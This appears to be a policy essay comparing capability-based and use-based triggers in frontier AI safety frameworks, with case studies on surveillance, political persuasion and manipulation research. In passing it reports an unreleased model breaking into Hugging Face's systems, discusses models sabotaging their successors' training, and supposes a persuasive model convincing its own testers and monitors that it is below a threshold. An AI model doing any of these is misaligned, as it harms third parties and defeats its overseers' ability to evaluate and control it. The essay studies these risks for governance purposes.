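# Capability Triggers and Use Triggers in the Governance of Frontier AI Models

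## Capability triggers and use triggers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks with software tools. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them to businesses, governments and the public. Some of their capabilities are dangerous if misused. Since 2023, developers have managed this risk mainly through frontier safety frameworks, which are policies they publish about their own models. A framework identifies dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and describes the tests used to detect them and the safeguards the developer adds once a model has them.

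Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies as well as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

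Such a framework depends very little on who the customer is or what they want the model for. A police force could use a model to track the movements of everyone in a city, or a campaign could use one to send a different message to every voter, without the model coming near any threshold. Any rule that stops them is of another kind, such as a company's usage policy (its terms on what customers may do), a government contract, a statute or an export control. These rules differ from the framework first in what triggers them.

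### Four triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes a rule or safeguard apply. Motoring has a familiar case of each kind.

A capability trigger depends on what a thing can do, no matter who uses it. An electric bicycle whose motor can push it to 45 km/h counts as a moped in much of Europe, even if its owner never rides anywhere near that fast. Similarly, an AI safeguard might apply because a model can help design a pathogen.

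A use trigger depends on the purpose or setting in which a model is used. Ordinary car insurance usually stops covering a driver who starts carrying passengers for money, even though the car and the driver haven't changed. A ban on using a model to track protesters works the same way.

A user trigger depends on who the customer or recipient is. For example, a rental company refuses a car to a person without a driving licence but rents the same car to someone who has one. A developer that refuses to sell to a particular country's army is applying a user trigger.

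A training-compute trigger depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model. This amount is easy to determine and roughly tracks the model's capability, but a newer model trained with less compute can be more capable than an older one trained with more. Legislators in the EU and California use training compute to decide which models are subject to special rules.

### How a framework works

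Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework starts from a harm and works backwards to the model.

Staff first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. They consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at a scale that could cause severe harm; and a combined area of automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). They then determine the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in each of these ways. The company calls this capability threshold a Critical Capability Level.

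For weapons, a model is at the critical level when, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI. The attacker in this definition is a hypothetical type that the testers have in mind, so the level doesn't depend on who the actual customer is. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. So far the lower tier exists for weapons and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

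Before a new model's first public release, the company then runs early-warning evaluations, which test the model on the specific scenarios from the first step. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time because an attacker would build a system around it. Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

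Models may improve a good deal between assessments, so each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but it can also involve moving the alert threshold if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

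Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can strip out any restrictions. Google DeepMind recommends a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This standard is the second level of a scale from the research institute RAND, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Other safeguards apply to people who use the model through Google's products. The company can train the model to refuse, monitor conversations, verify users, close accounts, and pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

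Before release, Google DeepMind estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a critical level, it also writes a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment, that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before the model is released. The argument can draw on how well the safeguards work, what rival models already offer, how often people have attempted the misuse, and the scope of the deployment, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. The deployment setting therefore matters, but mostly at this late stage, after a model has already reached a critical level.

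If a model reaches no level, Google DeepMind deems it to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment", reasoning that it should lack the capabilities needed for severe or significant harm.

The reasoning is sound for harms whose paths the staff have analysed. If every path to such a harm requires some minimal ability that the model lacks, no customer can use the model to cause it. But the argument cannot clear a model of any other harm. Mass surveillance is not one of the listed areas, so no test covers it and no safety case has to address it. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind points to other practices that address other risks, so it would be unfair to read the rule as a general licence to sell. "Acceptable" here covers only weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment.

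The recipient's identity matters early in one case, as a user trigger that removes scrutiny. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk.

Google makes nearly all of these judgements itself. Frontier Risk's newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes version 3.1 as an improvement on its predecessor, but one in which the process still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An outsider who suspected that a model had crossed a level would have little to check that suspicion against.

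### Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds

The first column of the central table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, has a broader heading, "Capability or usage threshold". For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

Two of the four rows concern chemical and biological weapons and are plain capability triggers. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. The other covers models that can replace the scarce experts now needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a pool of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. Without such a model, a well-funded team would have to recruit one of them.

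The row on misaligned AI systems differs in that it combines a use trigger with a capability trigger. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The same model may therefore fall outside the row when used in a chat window but inside it when given broad access to a company's training code. Anthropic expects the row to matter first within AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained, and later perhaps in government.

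The harm in this row is sabotage by the AI system itself, of a kind that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, so the row does not cover surveillance. Suppose an interior ministry gave a model the phone records of the entire country and came to depend on its reports. That reliance and access might well make the row apply. Anthropic would then have to consider whether the model could commit that kind of sabotage, but not whether the ministry should be reading the records.

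The remaining row, on automated research, also depends partly on what happens when people use models. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its baseline speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which more computing power and better algorithms together multiply a model's effective scale by 9. A year at double speed would fit in two years' progress and multiply it by 81. Google DeepMind has a similar level, for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates.

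At both companies, the thresholds based on actual use mainly cover the developer's own use. That is the easiest use for a developer to observe, but it is still hard to tell whether a threshold has been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR had examined the company's July models with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already met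 the threshold. Zinner also reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards "not yet". The public cannot determine who is right, because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong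 argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, crossing the automated-research threshold leads to security projects, comprehensive logging of critical development work, alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review.

Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For other concerns, the company refers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. A contract to supply a surveillance programme could pass that review because the policy has no threshold for surveillance. Any objection would have to rest on the Usage Policy.

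### Why developers chose capability

The industry's case for capability thresholds is mostly about measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's short brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them with the alternatives. Training compute is easy to measure, and until now models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers build risky models with less compute, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model while requiring evaluators to test many large harmless ones. The Forum would use a compute threshold as a first filter at most.

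A risk threshold would limit the probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum grants that this type of threshold ties a rule most directly to what society cares about. But frontier AI lacks aviation's decades of data and well-understood failure modes. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are, and they are easier to measure than risk thresholds.

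The Frontier Model Forum also calls thresholds based on outcomes a promising compromise. Under that approach, which Meta has adopted, a developer names the outcomes it wants to prevent, describes how someone might use a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model uniquely enables any of those scenarios. In its later report on risk taxonomy, the Forum combines the two approaches in sequence. A developer first applies a capability threshold, then judges whether a particular deployment is acceptable for models that cross it. Meta, for instance, distinguishes at that point between closed deployment, limited release and open weights. A model that never crosses the capability threshold may therefore never have its deployment assessed, which matters a great deal for harms that depend on use.

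The Frontier Model Forum itself concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss "important contextual factors" about how people use a system after release. It gives no reason to think those factors are minor.

Choosing which harms get a threshold is a separate decision. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks suit risks with four features. The model must add danger beyond that of existing tools. The harm must be severe and large in scale; the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. There must be a credible path to the harm. Finally, the harm must be one that could be immediate or irreversible, with little warning.

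Surveillance can be harmful, but it fits this list badly. The path to harm is entirely credible. But states watched their populations long before AI, so a sceptic can always call the added danger small, even if a model now does work that once took thousands of analysts. The harm is to privacy and political freedom, and it can't be measured in deaths or repair costs. It also tends to build up over years, programme by programme, without the sudden event that frameworks are meant to prevent. Political influence fits badly for much the same reasons. The Forum adds that most jurisdictions acknowledge the risks covered in frameworks, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other risks. This is true of surveillance, which some governments call repression and others call policing.

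The Forum also warns of "risk creep." If each developer counts only the risk that its own model adds, many small increases can add up to a large one without any model crossing a threshold. The Forum is discussing risks that frameworks already cover, but the warning seems to apply at least as well to harms that accumulate through ordinary use.

### One model, three customers

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds it below every threshold, and sells it to a hospital, a police data unit and a political campaign.

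The hospital, the police unit and the campaign all use the same abilities of the model (reading, matching, predicting and writing), and the same set of test results applies to all three. For scheduling, the hospital has the model read referral letters, match them to patient records, predict who will miss an appointment and write reminders. The police unit has it read number-plate logs, phone records and social media posts, match them to named people, predict who will attend the next protest and write a summary on each person. The campaign has it read the voter roll, match it to consumer data, predict who is wavering and write each of them a message.

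| | Hospital scheduler | Police data unit | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records that patients gave for their care | Location, phone and online records, mostly of people under no suspicion | Voter roll joined to purchased consumer data |
| Legal authority | Medical and privacy law | Police powers, with or without a warrant | Election, privacy and free-speech law |
| Scale | Thousands of patients | Everyone in a city | Millions of voters |
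| Target | People who asked for an appointment | People who may not know that anyone is watching | Voters, each with a separate message |
| Capability tests | Below every threshold | Below every threshold | Below every threshold |

The first four rows contain everything that makes the police case troubling, and a test of the model alone measures none of them. A training-compute trigger would not help either, since the model took the same computation to train whoever buys it. A user trigger could single out the police, but it would also stop them from using the model to plan shifts. Only a use trigger distinguishes the shift plan from the list of protesters. However, it requires somebody to find out what the police are doing with the model months after the sale, from data that the developer may never see and under legal powers that the developer is not well placed to judge.

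Adding a capability threshold for surveillance would burden the hospital as heavily as the police unit. Google DeepMind sets thresholds by identifying the minimal abilities that a path to harm requires. The police unit's project requires roughly the same abilities as running the hospital's appointments, so a threshold set at that level would cover nearly every useful model. Capability thresholds work better for biological weapons. Few customers have a legitimate need for step-by-step help with a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can restrict that help for almost everyone and make exceptions for vetted researchers. Apart from those exceptions, the developer does not need to consider who its customers are, which is an advantage for this kind of harm because the safeguard does not depend on buyers telling the truth.

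The campaign's use of a model comes closer to an existing threshold than the police's use does. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. A weaker model that a campaign uses to send ten million mildly persuasive messages stays below that level. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

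## Political persuasion in company safety frameworks

OpenAI originally listed persuasion among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but later dropped it. The trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI (2023) defined persuasion risk as the risk that a model's output, whether fixed text or conversation, convinces people to change their beliefs or to act on them. The category also included tests for deception and social engineering, such as tricking someone into revealing a password.

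### The 2023 persuasion levels

OpenAI graded models by the human work they could replace. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes effort, such as holding a long one-to-one conversation or producing a polished podcast. Once a model matches a given standard of human persuasion, anyone can produce content up to that standard for almost nothing.

| Level | How well the model persuades | What OpenAI expected to follow |
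|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote drives and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Well enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

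OpenAI called these risk levels speculative. It promised to release a model only if the model scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

So OpenAI was willing to sell a model at the medium level, which it compared to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". A model at that level is good enough for the campaign in the earlier example, which has a model write to every wavering voter. The old threshold would not have stopped that campaign, because OpenAI had set it for a much rarer model that persuades as well as a national figure.

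It is also unclear how anyone would have tested for that. Researchers can compare a model's essay with an op-ed by showing each to a different group of readers. But a national figure persuades people partly through fame, office and a party organisation, which a model does not have.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI replaced the trial version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired:

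1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
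5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

These criteria are close to the features the Frontier Model Forum looks for, with measurability added. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit them, but it did not assess persuasion against each one. Political persuasion fits some better than others.

The plausibility requirement is easy to meet. OpenAI's own 2023 text sketched how a very persuasive model could change the outcome of an election. But a changed election is not a severe harm by OpenAI's definition, so the path would have to lead to something worse, such as the new government starting a war or wrecking the economy.

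Political persuasion has more difficulty meeting the measurability criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The experiments described below measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, but a shift in one person's survey answer is far from showing that a model could change the result of a national vote. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Fortune for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a weapons attack or a cyberattack.

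Political persuasion does worst on severity. If a campaign wins power through deception and nobody dies, the harm doesn't count on this scale unless it also causes enormous financial losses. OpenAI could include the damage the winners do in office, since a bad policy in a large country can easily lose hundreds of billions of dollars. But it would then have to decide which election results are disasters, a judgement that a company is very poorly suited to make.

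Persuasion arguably meets OpenAI's novelty criterion. Parties and governments made propaganda long before 2021, but OpenAI asks whether they could have done it at the same scale and cost, and no small group could have held a separate conversation with each of five million voters.

Political persuasion may or may not meet the last criterion. Opinions usually change over months, during which opponents can respond, and voters can remove a bad government at the next election. But a country votes on one day and would rarely rerun an election just because a campaign misled voters. A government that wins by manipulation may also change the rules before the next election.

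The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this last criterion was the only technical explanation for the exclusion, and criticized it. He argued that persuasion could easily be impossible to undo, because the people who would have to undo it would be persuaded not to. A model at the old critical level could presumably convince its own testers that it was far below it.

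That argument is good for a model with extraordinary powers but weaker for an ordinary political campaign, which leaves its opponents and many journalists unpersuaded. Mowshowitz also seems to be wrong that only one criterion could explain the decision. When OpenAI explained why persuasion did not fit, it cited its "specific definition of severe harms", and a definition based on deaths and economic damage is enough by itself to exclude most political harm.

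Still, OpenAI does not seem to have applied the criteria equally strictly to all capabilities. It tracks AI self-improvement because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That path to harm is at least as loosely specified as one in which AI persuasion influences an election.

The 2025 framework also has Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. It left persuasion out of these categories too, although a serious risk that is hard to measure would seem to belong there.

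### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk of persuasion through its Model Spec (a published document on how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where media came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Such records can help people recognise a synthetic video, but they do much less about a misleading argument in a text message, which can persuade readers whether or not they know that a machine wrote it.

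Three of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted objected for different reasons. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried about companies changing their standards so that a risk loses priority just as systems come close to posing it. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states.

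Radsch's complaint goes beyond the missing threshold, so restoring the old category would only partly answer it. A test of the model alone gives the same score whether the listener is a child or an expert in rhetoric. Bogen's complaint is more directly about thresholds. Bogen argues that a developer that stops testing for a risk may not notice when its models reach it.

The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. This view has some merit because persuasive skill has good uses. Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that talking with a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories. A rule against persuasive models would restrict that use as well as propaganda.

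Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI can release a model with a "high" capability if the safeguards are good enough, so tracking persuasion would not necessarily have kept a very persuasive model off the market. The safeguards it has in mind include refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted users, and some of these overlap with what it already does about influence operations. But tracking persuasion would have required OpenAI to test each major model for it before release, submit the results to its internal Safety Advisory Group, and publish its findings, which it no longer has to do.

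Cybersecurity is a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, and a tracked risk can lead the company to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. In a separate incident, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Nothing in the framework could lead to a similar pause over persuasion.

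### OpenAI's rules on campaigning

The campaigning restrictions are the most concrete part of what replaced the threshold. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help centre page, defines political campaigning as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale that directly or implicitly advocate for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule covers every user, including private citizens, and OpenAI can restrict the accounts of people who break it.

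Campaigns can still use OpenAI's products for a good deal of their work:

| Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech or talking points for a person to deliver | Producing campaign emails, texts or robocalls |
| Brainstorming slogans that someone will deliver | Producing social media posts, comments or personalised ads |
| Summarising polls and analysing trends | Working out which voter or donor should get which message |
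| Writing internal memos and planning events | Running a public chatbot that talks to voters |

Human review does not make a banned use acceptable, so a campaign still breaks the rule if a volunteer reads and approves each personalised message before it goes out. OpenAI also bans fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and other imitations of grassroots support.

This is a use trigger, and it works almost in the opposite way to the 2023 levels. OpenAI now considers only how a campaign produces, targets and distributes its messages, and no longer how persuasive they are. A candidate may therefore have the model write the most moving speech it can and deliver that speech to 20 million people on national television, but may not have it write a dull reminder to vote for the party and text it to 20,000.

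The campaign in the earlier example would clearly break this rule by having the model write to each voter, and would probably break it earlier, by having the model decide who should get which message. Reading the voter roll and analysing the data might be allowed, although a separate rule restricts profiling people by their personal traits.

OpenAI's definition of political campaigning doesn't cover an organisation that has a model argue with people about a tax or a foreign war, as long as it never mentions a candidate or party and there is no ballot measure on the subject that year. The rules on lobbying, impersonation or foreign interference may apply, depending on who is behind the effort and whether they lie about who they are. The gap still matters because most political opinion forms, and can be influenced, outside election campaigns.

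OpenAI also has trouble detecting some breaches. Although it can see a request for a thousand versions of a fundraising email, it can't easily see that a staff member asked for a speech, which is allowed, and then pasted it into a mass mailing on another company's system. Company investigators find covert influence operations among their users, but they have to infer much of what happens outside their own systems.

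The campaigning rules restrict how OpenAI's customers use released models, whereas its 2023 promise not to release certain models bound the company itself. Outsiders could at least hold OpenAI to that promise, but OpenAI decides how closely to check whether customers follow the rules. It says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which suggests that it may relax them later.

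### A risk category without tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which again covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI published it to show how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU, whose code of practice requires developers to assess manipulation. The Preparedness Framework remains in force for what OpenAI considers the most serious risks.

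OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company defines harmful manipulation as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and names influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This category covers political persuasion much more directly than a measure of harm based on deaths and financial losses does.

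The bar for severe harm is also lower in this document. The definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. An influence campaign still doesn't fit this definition well, because it usually consists of thousands of small contacts rather than a single incident. But OpenAI lists manipulation separately, so it doesn't have to express harm to an election as a number of deaths.

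OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers with descriptions and examples. Harmful manipulation gets only a short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. The company also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but has only begun to work out how to assess manipulation.

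OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable for release. It has no tiers for manipulation, so no manipulation test result can by itself show that a model has become too risky to release.

OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, although it describes most of them as exploratory and warns that they may change substantially. It had also written rough levels for manipulation in 2023. Even if it doesn't know enough to write sensible tiers for manipulation, it could have published rough ones with the same caveats.

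The case for monitoring is stronger than the case for having no tiers at all. Someone who monitors actual use can see that one customer is running 4,000 accounts, or that messages about a candidate have jumped in the week before a vote, which no test before release can show. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has begun. If investigators need six weeks to be sure and the election is in four, they will confirm the campaign two weeks after the vote.

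OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the older framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reasons it gave concern cyberattacks, monitoring and alignment, and it said nothing about bringing persuasion back. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 thresholds to designate Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity.

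### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the level, specified that the change in people's beliefs and behaviour would happen "over the course of interactions with the model".

Google DeepMind's threshold is much narrower because it refers to interactions with a model. On its plain wording, it could apply to a campaign bot that chats with voters, but not to a text message that a model wrote or a video that it scripted. It therefore leaves out the most familiar kind of political advertising, while OpenAI's 2023 definition covered both fixed texts and conversations.

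Manipulation has an alert threshold, like the other misuse risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) includes harmful manipulation among the areas the company assesses. The score that should set off the alert is hard to choose, because testers have to decide how large a change in a volunteer's opinion would be alarming in the outside world. In a cyberattack test, they can check whether the model broke into a protected system.

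Google DeepMind's tests build on research it published in March 2026. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured participants' opinions and then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group received material that did not involve AI, the second talked with a model that had no explicit instruction to manipulate, and the third talked with a model that was explicitly instructed to manipulate. Afterwards, the researchers measured opinions again, gave participants a chance to act on them, and explained the purpose of the study.

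In the finance studies, people made choices in simulated investment scenarios. The model was least effective at manipulating people in the health studies, where it tried to change which dietary supplements they preferred. Success in one area did not predict success in another.

That last finding is a problem for a general threshold. If a model can talk people into bad investments but not into bad supplements, no single measure can describe how manipulative it is. King reasonably concludes that each high-stakes setting needs its own test. We can therefore infer little about elections from a good result in finance. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Many political beliefs are deeply held and personal, and King says the company is still exploring how to study such beliefs ethically.

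The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked. It used them most often when the researchers explicitly told it to manipulate. So the amount of manipulation depends partly on how the person using the model instructs it.

Models don't often refuse such instructions either, at least on ordinary political subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports August 2025 results for four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models attempted persuasion on nearly every controversial or conspiratorial topic, and less often on plainly harmful ones. By the time of the follow-up, the newer GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse. Developers would find it much harder to justify training a model to refuse to argue for lower taxes than training it to refuse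 to recruit for terrorists.

Google DeepMind is no longer alone in setting such a threshold. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds.

### Open and covert persuasion

The FAR.AI study cites growing evidence that language models can be at least as persuasive as humans in many domains. On OpenAI's old scale, a model that persuaded better than a typical person would be above medium. Under the 2023 rules, the company would have had to decide whether such a model had reached the high level, described as a "country-wide change agent". If it had, the company could not have released it until safeguards lowered the score.

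Persuasion can also be slower and less visible than an open argument. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot covertly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up, and changes one mind in a hundred. Arguing openly in a single conversation would change 20 in a hundred.

The covert version is 20 times less persuasive per person than the open one, so a test of skill would rank it far lower, but it can still change more minds if it reaches enough people. If ten million people use the chatbot, the covert version changes 100,000 minds. To change as many, open conversations would need 500,000 participants, or one in 20 users. Many campaigns would struggle to get one voter in 20 to sit through a political argument with a machine, and those who agreed would often be supporters already.

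### Skill, scale and targeting

Once a model is reasonably competent, its skill in one conversation probably doesn't predict much about the harm that most political campaigns can do with it.

Suppose a campaign has a thousand canvassers who each hold 30 conversations in an evening, for a total of 30,000. A model that held a million conversations the same evening would have about 33 times as many. Being three times as persuasive as a canvasser would be a real advantage, but a much smaller one, and a model that was only as persuasive as a canvasser would still have the advantage in numbers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* also connects low cost with persuasive skill, warning that political actors could try to manipulate hundreds of thousands of social media users with highly targeted messages.

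Where a campaign changes votes can matter as much as how many it changes. In a country with 500 electoral districts, a campaign that contacts ten million voters and changes one vote in a hundred would change 100,000 votes. If it spread its effort evenly, it would gain 200 votes in each district, which would rarely change a result. If it contacted voters only in the 20 most closely contested districts, it would gain 5,000 votes in each and may well decide the election. The model is equally persuasive in both cases, and capability tests do not measure which voters a campaign contacts.

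Concealment can make a political campaign more harmful without making its messages more convincing. Rivals cannot answer messages they don't know about, and voters cannot take into account the motives of a sender they can't identify. Both problems make the contest less fair, even if the messages change few votes.

Skill matters most in the case Mowshowitz fears, where a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Its user would need only a handful of conversations with the right generals, judges or election officials, not ten million. Rules about bulk messaging would not reliably prevent that. A capability threshold is the natural tool here, and it makes sense to test for this capability before release, since the model might also persuade the people who monitor it afterwards.

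Google DeepMind's threshold fits this extreme case fairly well but is a bad fit for ordinary campaigns, which OpenAI's campaigning rules handle fairly well. Those rules hardly address the extreme case. A company could use both approaches. OpenAI had the beginnings of both in 2023, and its reasons for dropping its threshold are much stronger for the medium level than for the critical one.

Covert persuasion by a chatbot, as in the imagined case above, falls mostly outside both approaches. A political campaign can't make somebody else's chatbot argue with its users, because the chatbot is controlled by the developer or by a business that has built a product on the developer's model. Campaigning rules can bind such a business if the hidden argument concerns a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The developer is bound mainly by its own promises, such as the ban in OpenAI's Model Spec on manipulating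 political views. Users would be unlikely to notice a breach, since each would see only an assistant that occasionally disagreed with them about the economy.

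## Intelligence analysis and mass surveillance

Governments can do more harm with an ordinary model than most customers can, because they already hold large amounts of data about people and have the power to arrest, deport or prosecute them.

The public knows only part of what intelligence agencies do with frontier models. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the US president's budget office, collects a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes from this inventory all AI that the intelligence community uses and any AI that is part of a national security system. A national security system is, broadly, a computer system used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or one that handles classified information.

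The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models for mission work on the Pentagon's classified networks, partly through the data-analysis company Palantir. It also reports that the government plans to use AI, again through Palantir, to track undocumented immigrants' locations and financial activity in real time.

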